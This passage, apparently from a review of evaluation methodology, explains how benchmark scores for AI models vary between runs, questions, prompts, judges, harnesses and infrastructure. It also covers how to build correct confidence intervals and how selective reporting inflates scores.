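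Larger benchmarks need fewer repeat runs. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations over eight runs of up to almost 5 points on AIME, under 2 on GPQA and under 0.5 on its other, mostly larger benchmarks. *GIM* (2026) ran each model five times on 820 questions, and a single run would have ranked the models in much the same order. But a large benchmark loses this advantage when evaluators split its results into categories. *SudoBench* ran five models five times each on the whole benchmark and examined success rates that were each based on 45 pairs of scenarios. On average, the rate from a single run differed from the five-run average by 3.0 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.

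Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that obeyed the rules, scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings' averages differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

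### The same questions every time

All of these experiments repeat a fixed set of questions, so they measure uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. Running SWE-Bench Verified ten thousand times would not show how a model would have done on 500 other tasks.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports that a new version of a coding agent scored 4.1 points more than the old one on 128 tasks from 19 code repositories. The gain was 2.9 standard deviations when measured against run-to-run variation alone, so the new version was very probably better on those tasks. The researchers then tested whether the gain would hold for other repositories by treating the 19 as a sample. The *p*-value was 0.04, above the limit of 0.025 they had set, so they did not accept the gain as established beyond those 19 repositories.

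The choice of questions can easily add more uncertainty to a score than random variation between runs. It was the larger source of uncertainty in *SudoBench*. Zhou and colleagues estimate that with their 99 programming problems, repeating the test any number of times would narrow the confidence interval for a score on new problems by at most 23%.

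## Separating variation between questions from variation between runs

Repeating a test on the same questions shows how much chance affects the score on those questions, but not how the model would do on others. If each question has several runs, an evaluator can learn about both by splitting the variance of the outcomes into question variance, which comes from differences in the model's success probability between questions, and run variance, which comes from different outcomes on the same question. The sizes of the two parts determine how wide an interval should be, and whether another run or another question would narrow it more.

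### Splitting the variance

Suppose the questions come at random from a large pool. Let *p* be the model's success probability on a question and *p̄* the average of *p* over the pool. Question variance is the variance of *p*, which equals the average of *p*² minus *p̄*². Run variance is the average of *p* × (1 − *p*), which equals *p̄* minus the average of *p*². In the sum of the two, the average of *p*² cancels:

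question variance + run variance = *p̄* − *p̄*² = *p̄* × (1 − *p̄*)

The total therefore depends only on the expected score, and is 0.25 for any model that scores 50%. The average of *p*² determines how the total splits into question variance and run variance. For model S, this average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, so the question variance is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 and the run variance is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. Model V has the same success probability on every question, so its question variance is 0 and its run variance is 0.25.

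If the evaluator draws *N* questions and runs each one *R* times, the variance of the score is:

(question variance + run variance / *R*) / *N*

Averaging *R* attempts at a question divides the variance of the chance part by *R*, but it does nothing to the question's difficulty. Averaging over *N* independently drawn questions divides everything by *N*. The square root of the result is the standard error for generalized accuracy. The table gives it in percentage points for 100 questions:

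| | Question variance | Run variance | 1 run | 5 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0.20 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Model V | 0 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Miller, who applied this decomposition to language model tests in 2024, works through the case in the last row. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance of the score by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many runs are added.

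### What the spread between runs leaves out

Across runs on the same 100 questions, S's scores have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, because only the run variance of 0.05 contributes to it. An evaluator who ran S several times and used this spread as the standard error of one score would report an interval of about ±4.4 points. That interval would contain the true generalized accuracy about 62% of the time instead of 95%. Averaging five runs would shrink the interval to about ±2 points but hardly improve the estimate, so the interval would contain the true value only a third of the time.

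Wang finds this mistake in the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents. The same mistake is possible in charts that track a model's score during training, where every point comes from the same questions even if the curve looks smooth.

Many attempts at a small set of questions can still leave a wide interval. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested models on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark where answers combine facts from several documents. GPT-5 with web search attempted each question 64 times and scored 77.3%, with a 95% interval of 68.9% to 85.8%. If the 3,200 attempts had been independent, the interval would have been about 75.9% to 78.8%. The paper gives the formula for the narrower interval in its methods, but its published intervals are the wider, correct kind.

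### Estimating the two parts

Evaluators can observe the share of attempts that succeeded on each question, but not the underlying success probability. After five runs of V, these shares differ between questions by chance, with a variance of about 0.05, even though V has the same success probability on every question. The variance of the shares exceeds question variance by run variance divided by the number of runs, *R*, so the evaluator has to subtract that amount.

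The estimate of run variance, by contrast, has to be corrected upward. If a question has 2 successes in 5 attempts, multiplying the shares of successes and failures gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is too low on average because the shares are themselves estimated from the same five attempts. Multiplying by *R*/(*R* − 1), where *R* is the number of attempts, corrects this and gives 0.24 × 5/4 = 0.30. Averaging the corrected values over all questions gives the estimate of run variance.

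These corrections are still needed when there are more questions, because the bias is present in every question. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, using five answers per question to estimate the question variance of the difference between two models. Without the correction, the typical error was about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

The omission probably also explains a puzzling result in Mustahsan and colleagues. They measure the intraclass correlation, which is question variance as a share of total variance (0.80 for S and 0 for V). On the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, GPT-4o's value fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. They conclude that evaluators need 8 to 16 runs for a stable estimate on the easier levels and 32 on the hardest. But their formula uses the variance of the question averages without the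 subtraction. With two runs, that alone would raise the estimate from a true value of 0.56 to about 0.64, so most of the fall looks like a bias that the subtraction would have removed.

The results for each question also give a much better estimate of the spread between runs than the run totals do. Wang simulated five runs of 100 coin-toss questions, which is model V. When the variance of the score was estimated from the five totals, the estimate's own variance was about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate. A standard deviation estimated from the totals will typically be wrong by about a third, while one estimated question by question will be within a few percent. The question-by-question estimate works only if luck on one question is independent of luck on the others, as it normally is when the model answers each question separately.

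These estimates all require more than one run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers benchmarks graded by a language model, repeats each measurement three times for this reason. However, one run is enough for an interval on generalized accuracy, because that interval needs only the total variance, which can be calculated from the score. An evaluator who ran S or V once and reported 50% with a standard error of 5 points would be right in either case.

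### Why the share alone can mislead

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the intraclass correlation beside the score, and argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation also improves. Comparing correlations makes sense for two models with the same average score. Their total variances are equal, so the one with the higher correlation has less variance between runs.

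Comparing correlations can mislead when the models' average scores differ. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63. The paper presents this as evidence that GPT-5 is much more consistent. Yet the published figures imply that the variance between runs was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was consistent in that it failed nearly every attempt, and its correlation was low because there was little variance either between questions or between runs. Reporting the two variances separately avoids this confusion and adds only one number.

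### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues used their LeetCode results to measure both kinds of variation for a whole leaderboard. They took the 100 most recent free problems on 22 March 2026 and dropped one because GPT-4.1 had returned no replies to it under one prompt. Their medians cover 14 of the 16 models because the other two had run under inconsistent or uncontrollable settings.

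Treating a model's five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent attempts, the same shortcut that failed for model S, gives a pooled interval. For the median model, it was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99. Three models show the range, under the more detailed of the two prompts:

| Model | Score | Pooled interval, width in points | Correct width for new problems | Correct width for the same 99 | Most that repetition could narrow a one-run interval for new problems |
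|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 | 23% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 2% |

The pooled interval is too narrow for new problems by a factor of √(1 + (*R* − 1) × *ρ*), where *R* is the number of runs and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. The median correlation was 0.74, which for five runs gives a factor of 1.99, close to the 2.05 that the researchers measured by resampling the problems and their runs. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled intervals contained the true value for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, while intervals from resampling contained it about 95% of the time.

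The last column of the table comes from the ratio of the variance after one run to the variance after unlimited runs. This ratio is 1 + run variance / question variance, which is 1.25 for S. Its median in the experiment was 1.34. Interval width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs could narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Most of that narrowing comes from the first five runs. After those, run variance accounts for 6.4% of the remaining variance in the median model's score, and removing it completely would narrow the interval by about 3% more.

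With the correct intervals, the leaderboard is much less informative than it looks. Twelve of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models could not be told apart at the 95% level, including all of the top three. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, at 86.7%, but came first in only 57% of the resampled leaderboards. Claude Haiku 4.5, in fourteenth place, was the only model whose rank could be determined exactly from the data.

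"Unresolved" here refers to new problems. Qwen-Turbo beat Qwen-Max by 3.8 points, but it is uncertain which would do better on new problems. On these 99 problems, the gap is more than four standard errors because both models have very low run variance, so a reader who cared only about this set could be confident that Qwen-Turbo did better on it.

### How far these figures carry over

Zhou and colleagues describe their results as measurements of one benchmark at one temperature, 0.3. Researchers who sample many answers per question usually use temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, where run variance would probably be higher. The problems came from one range of dates rather than a random draw, so the interval for new problems applies to an idealised population. The online judge may also have added some run variance, because the same program can pass or exceed the time limit depending on how fast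 the judge runs.

The split between steady and changeable questions matters most. A benchmark with more questions of medium difficulty for the model would have more run variance, and other experiments have found higher run variance. Wang reports that success probabilities in his data roughly follow a U-shaped Beta distribution with parameters *p̄* and 1 − *p̄*, which implies that question variance and run variance are equal. If so, repetition could narrow an interval by up to 29%, twice the figure for the median model on LeetCode.

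Searching for security flaws seems to involve even more luck. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten inexpensive models look for 95 known flaws in published software, with four passes over each. Of the flaws a model found at least once under given settings, it missed 62% on at least one other pass. For comparison, the figure would be about 30% for model S and 93% for model V. An evaluator who relied on the LeetCode result and ran these models only once would have missed a third of the flaws they found in four passes.

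### More questions or more runs

If questions cost nothing and the evaluator can afford a fixed number of attempts, new questions are always at least as good as repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues show this by replacing *N* × *R* in the variance formula with the total number of attempts:

variance of the score = question variance / *N* + run variance / attempts

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, while the second stays the same however the evaluator divides the attempts. With 500 attempts at S, five runs of 100 questions give a standard error of 4.6 points, while one run of 500 questions gives 2.2. For V, both designs give 2.2 because all its questions are equally hard.

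But good questions are expensive. Someone has to write them, check the answers and keep them out of training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore give each new question a cost and each attempt another, so the budget is *N* × (cost per question + *R* × cost per attempt). Minimising the variance for a given budget leads to this number of runs:

*R* = √((run variance × cost per question) / (question variance × cost per attempt))

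For example, if a question costs as much as 100 runs, the best design for S has √(0.05 × 100 / 0.20) = 5 runs per question. If runs become ten times as expensive, as they might when an agent works for hours on each task, the best number falls to about 1.6.

On the LeetCode problems, the rule gives about 0.53 × √(cost per question / cost per attempt) runs per question. The result rises above one when a question costs more than 3.5 times as much as an attempt. But the number of runs must be whole, and for a fixed budget a second run reduces the variance only when a question costs more than about seven times as much as an attempt. Five runs are best when a question costs 88 times as much. Missing the best number loses little precision, particularly when questions are expensive. If questions were ten times cheaper than that, using five runs would make the interval 9% wider than the best design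 for the same money. If they were ten times more expensive, it would be only 1.3% wider. The researchers describe the rule as illustrative, because real costs vary between problems and models.

The rule assumes that the evaluator can get more questions and wants to know about the wider population of questions. Someone who has already run every question in an existing benchmark can only add repeat runs. Repeats are also the only way to reduce uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark itself, because variance between questions doesn't contribute to it. They are more useful when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and Wang finds that run variance is usually the larger part of what remains.

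One reason to repeat a test is to learn how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from the runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, followed by more questions if the pilot shows that repetition would gain little. They checked this approach by using half the problems to estimate the ratio of the variance with one run to the variance with unlimited runs, then comparing the result with the other half. With two runs, the average error was about 0.26, which is large given that the median ratio of 1.34 is only 0.34 above the minimum of 1. A pilot this small can distinguish a model like S from one like V, but it can't show whether the possible gain from repetition for a particular model is 10% or 20%.

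### Lowering the temperature

Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to make scores steadier. Miller warns that this can turn run variance into question variance, which repeated runs don't reduce. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets only the questions with a success probability above 0.5 right. Run variance falls from 0.167 to zero, but question variance triples from 0.083 to 0.25. One run of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points at either temperature. Repeated runs could reduce that to 2.9 points at the original temperature, but they can't reduce it at temperature 0.

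Lowering the temperature to 0 can also shift the score. If the success probabilities range from one third to 1 instead, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, which overstates how the model performs at its normal setting. In Wang's comparisons of real models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question variance was larger at temperature 0.2 and run variance was larger at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

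For multiple-choice tests where the model answers with a single token and no prior reasoning, a better way to remove run variance is to score each question by the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This has the same effect as averaging unlimited runs but takes only one. It doesn't work for agents or for models that reason at length before they answer.

### Mixed models

The methods so far analyse each AI model's results separately. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST also fits a statistical model to many AI models' results at once. It uses generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. The simplest version for a benchmark is:

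log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. "Mixed" means that the analysis estimates some quantities, such as each model's ability, as fixed values and treats others, such as the difficulties, as random draws from a distribution. The spread of that distribution corresponds to question variance. An analysis can also include more levels. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), for instance, groups tasks into scenarios and separates variation between tasks from variation between repeated attempts.

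NIST applied its statistical models to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages). On GPQA Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals. NIST also estimated that chemistry questions were harder for the language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties, either because people and language models struggle with different questions or because the labels are poor.

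The models averaged roughly 83% on both the table problems and the logic problems described earlier, which are two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Each answer scores 0 or 1, so the total variance on each task is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, and the task with more variance between questions must have less between runs. More of the variance lies between questions on the table problems, so repeated runs would help more on the logic problems. Guessing may contribute to the variance between runs on the logic problems, since the only answers are "valid" and "invalid".

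The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The standard version assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that a single number describes how hard a question is for every AI model. Model S would break the bell-curve assumption because its success probabilities fall into three clumps, two of which, at 0 and 1, correspond to infinite log-odds. Real results can come fairly close to this, as the LeetCode problems did. NIST claims the gain in precision only for well-specified statistical models, and notes that these models offer some ways to check their assumptions. A simple average over questions is a useful check because it doesn't assume a bell curve. If the two methods give clearly different scores, the evaluator should suspect the statistical model.

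### When results vary more than coin tosses

If a model attempts a question four times, with a 50% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, all four outcomes will be the same 12.5% of the time. Overdispersion means that the number of successes varies more across questions than this kind of calculation predicts, with more questions having four successes or none and fewer having two.

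Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found strong signs of it on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. They added one number, *κ*, to the ability-minus-difficulty equation to account for the extra spread. The equation then gives only a model's average success probability on a question. The actual probability is drawn at random around that average and tends to fall further from it when *κ* is smaller. With an average of 50% and *κ* equal to 1, all four attempts have the same outcome 55% of the time.

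Adding *κ* made the statistical model fit much better on both benchmarks. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the usual methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. Ignoring overdispersion would have made little difference to the order of the agents, but it could have misled a reader about whether two neighbours really differed. Simecek and colleagues repeated the analysis on their security flaws and also found a far better fit, by more than seven standard errors on a measure of how well a model predicts held-out data. The UK AI Security Institute reports a better fit for agents' results on GAIA.

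The cause of the extra spread matters more to an evaluator than its size. One explanation is that models have different strengths. If a question is hard for most models but one has learned the method, that model will succeed on all four attempts where the equation predicts two successes. Its attempts are still independent, and the variance formula at the start of this section still holds, because the formula uses each model's own results on each question rather than a difficulty shared across models.

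Alternatively, the attempts may influence one another or share a cause. For example, a search tool may be down for an afternoon, or a provider may return a stored answer. Five attempts then contain less information than five independent ones, and dividing the run variance by five makes the interval too narrow. A better fit with *κ* does not show which explanation is right, since both produce too many questions with identical outcomes across attempts.

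Zhou and colleagues checked their own data for shared causes. Pass rates for the five runs differed by at most 0.8 points under the detailed prompt and 1.4 under the short one, well within what chance would produce, and consecutively numbered runs agreed no more often than other pairs. But they had sent all five requests for a problem in the same batch and did not know the order in which the provider handled them. Their checks could not have detected a stored answer returned all five times, or a drift over the hours the batch took. To test for these effects, they suggest recording the time of each request or interleaving the runs.

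## Finding systematic effects that more runs do not remove

Recording the time of each request helps find only causes that change during a test. A prompt, grader, harness, time limit or computer that stays the same throughout shifts every run's score in the same way, so the scores can be close to each other even when an equally reasonable setup would have produced scores several points higher or lower.

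### A narrower interval around a shifted value

Suppose a model would average 50% over all reasonable prompts, but the evaluator's one prompt lowers its expected score to 47%. The table shows how often a 95% interval from one run would contain 50%, if the questions are a random draw from a large pool:

| Questions | Width of the interval | Chance that it contains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 91% |
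| 500 | ±4.4 points | 73% |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | 23% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | Almost zero |

With 100 questions, the shift is small compared with the chance variation, so the interval still usually contains 50%, but with 10,000 questions it almost never does. The interval is still correct for the expected score under that one prompt, and it misleads only readers who assume it covers other prompts.

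*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Three language models judged 4,676 of these matches, each with five wordings of the judging instructions. Messing checked how often an interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all fifteen combinations. This coverage was reasonable with samples of 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000.

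### Which choices to average over

An evaluator can average over a choice when each option gives a fair version of the same test and nobody cares about one in particular. Different wordings of the same instructions usually meet both conditions. If the choice of wording typically shifts the expected score by 2 points, averaging over four wordings reduces that error to about 1 point, while running one wording four times leaves it at 2.

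Some choices change what is being tested, such as the time limit, whether the model's reasoning is switched on, and whether it has internet access. The evaluator should report a separate score for each setting. An average of scores under a one-hour and a ten-hour time limit, for example, doesn't describe the model's performance under either limit.

Judge models fall between the two. Evaluators pick them deliberately, and a reader may want to know one particular judge's result. But a claim that 6% of a model's answers are unsafe shouldn't depend on which judge graded them. Averaging over several judges makes sense for that claim, as long as the evaluator also publishes each judge's result.

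### A model of the error sources

Messing calls his framework total evaluation error. It adapts generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to separate the effects of raters, test questions and occasions on a person's test score. He models each outcome as the sum of an overall average, separate effects for the question, prompt, temperature and model (either the judge or the model under test), and a remainder that includes random variation between runs. For agents, the harness counts as part of the prompt.

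The sum also includes interactions between pairs of these factors. For example, judge and question interact if one judge is stricter than another only about medical advice. Messing treats questions and prompts as random draws from a larger population, and temperatures and models as fixed choices.

To estimate the size of each effect, the evaluator needs to run a pilot that tests every question with every prompt and has every judge score every answer. A mixed model, the kind of analysis NIST used to estimate question difficulty, then estimates the variance for each effect. With only one prompt and one judge, no analysis can estimate the prompt and judge variances, because the same prompt and judge affect every outcome.

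Once the variances are known, the evaluator can project the precision of designs that nobody has run. Leaving out temperature and some smaller terms, the variance of the average score with *N* questions, *V* prompts, *M* judges and *R* runs is:

question / *N* + prompt / *V* + judge / *M* + (question × prompt) / (*N* × *V*) + (question × judge) / (*N* × *M*) + (prompt × judge) / (*V* × *M*) + run / (*N* × *V* × *M* × *R*)

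Each name stands for the variance from that source, and × marks an interaction. More questions shrink every term with *N* in the denominator, but do not change the prompt term, the judge term or their interaction. More runs shrink only the last term.

Suppose, for illustration, that the question variance is 0.10, and that changing the prompt typically moves the score by 2 points and changing the judge by 3. Ignoring the other terms, 100 questions with one prompt and one judge give a standard error of 4.8 points. Increasing the number of questions to 1,000 reduces it to 3.7. Using three prompts and three judges on the original 100 questions reduces it to 3.8, with 900 judgments instead of 1,000 and no new questions to write.

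### When the judge matters most

Messing first applied the method to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work. Four models each responded to 36 prompts, which gave 141 responses excluding three refusals. Three judge models marked each response as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repetitions.

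The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. The interaction between judge and question accounted for another 16.7%, and the interaction between judge and prompt wording for 12.4%, so 73% of the variance involved the judge. Differences between questions within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%, but the 12.4% interaction means that its effect depended on the judge.

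Most responses were plainly safe, and judges rated 94% of them safe. The judges disagreed about borderline cases, for example over whether a refusal was firm enough. A benchmark with more borderline responses might well have a different split.

Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges, instead of the usual one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the original cost. Most evaluators who can afford the full set would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

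Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ, so the 43.8% is only a rough guide to any other panel. The broader finding is more reliable, since the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of the three. But judges can agree and still be wrong. If all three accept a dangerous answer because it sounds cautious, the average will be wrong however precise it is, and only a comparison with trusted human labels can expose the error. If one judge applies the rules incorrectly, averaging keeps a third of its error, so the evaluator should correct or remove that judge.

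### Why estimates of prompt effects disagree

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Messing found almost the reverse. Answers are scored with a key instead of a judge, so the remaining sources of variance are the questions, the prompts, the temperature and the models tested. With 200 questions, four prompts and three models, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. All the terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% together, and average accuracy under the four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

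The pilot results changed the best plan for a fixed budget, which became to use new questions until all 200 were gone and then add prompts. At the larger budgets, this plan roughly halved the error compared with using a single prompt. Spending two thirds of the budget on repeat runs made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as under this plan. But the halving depends on the small pool of questions. MMLU has thousands, so an evaluator with the whole benchmark would start adding prompts much later.

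Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report a much larger figure in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in MMLU and other benchmarks in ways that should not change the correct answer, and attributed up to half of the variance in a model's performance to these alterations. A single alteration changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

Much of the contrast with 2.7% arises because Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single outcomes, whereas Messing divides up the variance of the average score. If a new prompt wording makes a model gain some questions and lose others, the changes largely cancel in the average. Suppose half the variance of single outcomes comes from this interaction between wording and question, and the other half from differences between questions. With 200 questions and four prompts, the interaction variance is divided by 800 and the question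 variance by 200, so the interaction would make up only 20% of the variance of the average.

Romanou and colleagues also ran each model only once on each version of a question, so their estimate of the alteration's effect includes random variation between runs. They therefore call the estimate an upper bound.

The alterations themselves were also harsher. Messing's prompts had to keep the same task, question text, answer format and scoring. Romanou and colleagues added typing errors, split and merged words, surrounded prompts with stray characters, and inserted personas or emotional phrases. The table gives the drop in accuracy under the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

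| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Stray characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Picking the most harmful alteration exaggerates the typical drop, but typing errors lowered every model's score. Paraphrases, the alteration most like Messing's rewordings, made little difference except to GPT-5. So the two papers mostly agree that a clean rewording has a small effect on the average score, while messy input can have a large one.

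The share of variance due to prompts can depend heavily on which prompts are included. Messing excluded one prompt whose replies were often cut off before they reached an answer, because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would raise the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding it is reasonable for measuring knowledge, since no careful evaluator would use it. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs with hurried users should include typing errors and incomplete instructions about as often as users produce them.

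### Memory, time and other infrastructure

Agents install software, run programs and start long calculations, so the computer they work on is part of the test. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. These ranged from a strict maximum at the memory and processing power the benchmark recommends for each task to no limit.

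The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Two different causes lie behind it:

| Change in limit | Infrastructure failures | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit to three times the recommended amount | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks | Within chance variation |
| Three times the recommended amount to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |

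Under the strict limit, the system shut down any task that exceeded its memory allowance for even a moment. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of these failures, but the agent would usually have failed those tasks anyway. Above that level, extra memory let the agent solve tasks in new ways, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-analysis tools, which uses up the memory before they have written any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less. The limit therefore affects which models succeed as well as how many tasks each one solves.

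On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, the effect was much smaller. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that providing five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because its servers were busier at some hours, but did not measure this.

Time limits can have a similar effect, since an agent can take fewer steps before the deadline when the server is slow. The rounding effects that Yuan and colleagues measured are even harder to notice, because an evaluator who always uses the same graphics processors and batch size at temperature 0 may get identical results every time.

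Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher maximum, far enough apart to prevent accidental failures but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the recommended amount met this condition, while removing the limit changed the score by 6 points. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the setups are documented and matched. That threshold is a rule of thumb from a few experiments, mostly with Anthropic's own models.

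### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Harnesses can change scores far more than memory can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, so a model has to work out both by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, and 100% means it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap, scoring 97.5% in its adapted harness and 49.8% in the standard one.

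The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with harness settings. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the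 model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it uses the same two settings in its own products, so they are relevant to what customers will experience.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score shows that it can learn these games and play them as efficiently as people when it keeps its reasoning, so 70.3% is not the limit of its ability. The 70.3% measures how well the model does when it must decide for itself what to write down, a capability that matters to anyone whose software doesn't preserve the model's reasoning.

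Only the standard scores come from the same harness for every company's models. On those scores, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Claude's 81.2% would mean comparing results from different tests. Even the shared harness may suit some models better than others, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning is no longer available. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the harness for each, which is right because the two conditions measure different things.

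Some benchmarks have been run with enough harnesses to treat the harnesses as a sample. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six harnesses. Particular pairings of model and harness typically scored 3.5 points above or below what the overall performance of each would predict. The leaderboard's published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, but Messing's intervals, which included the variation between harnesses, overlapped for all 16. These wider intervals suit a claim about which model is better in general, while a company that has already chosen a harness needs only the results from that harness.

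### How selection turns chance into bias

Random variation between runs averages out only if the evaluator reports all the runs. An evaluator who reports the best one turns it into a systematic effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected excess of the best of *K* runs over the true average is the standard deviation multiplied by a number that grows with *K*. For a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the results are:

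| Runs | Expected excess of the best run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

Averaging ten runs would leave a standard error of about 0.5 points, so reporting only the best of ten discards useful data and gives a less accurate result. Taking the best of more runs increases the upward bias. The best score also looks more reliable than it is, because it varies by only about 0.9 points from one set of ten runs to the next, less than a single run's score does.

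A rule about which results to retry can be a less obvious form of selection. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues first ran each public game with one model or setting. If the score was below 80, they ran the game again with a stronger one and kept the higher score. They disclose the rule, and most of the improvement over earlier scores surely comes from their harness, since the same GPT-5.6 Sol model went from 13% to 95%. But the rule would raise scores even if the second attempt were no stronger. If a model scores 60 or 90 on a game with equal probability, its average is 75. Retrying after every 60 and keeping the higher score raises the expected result to 82.5.

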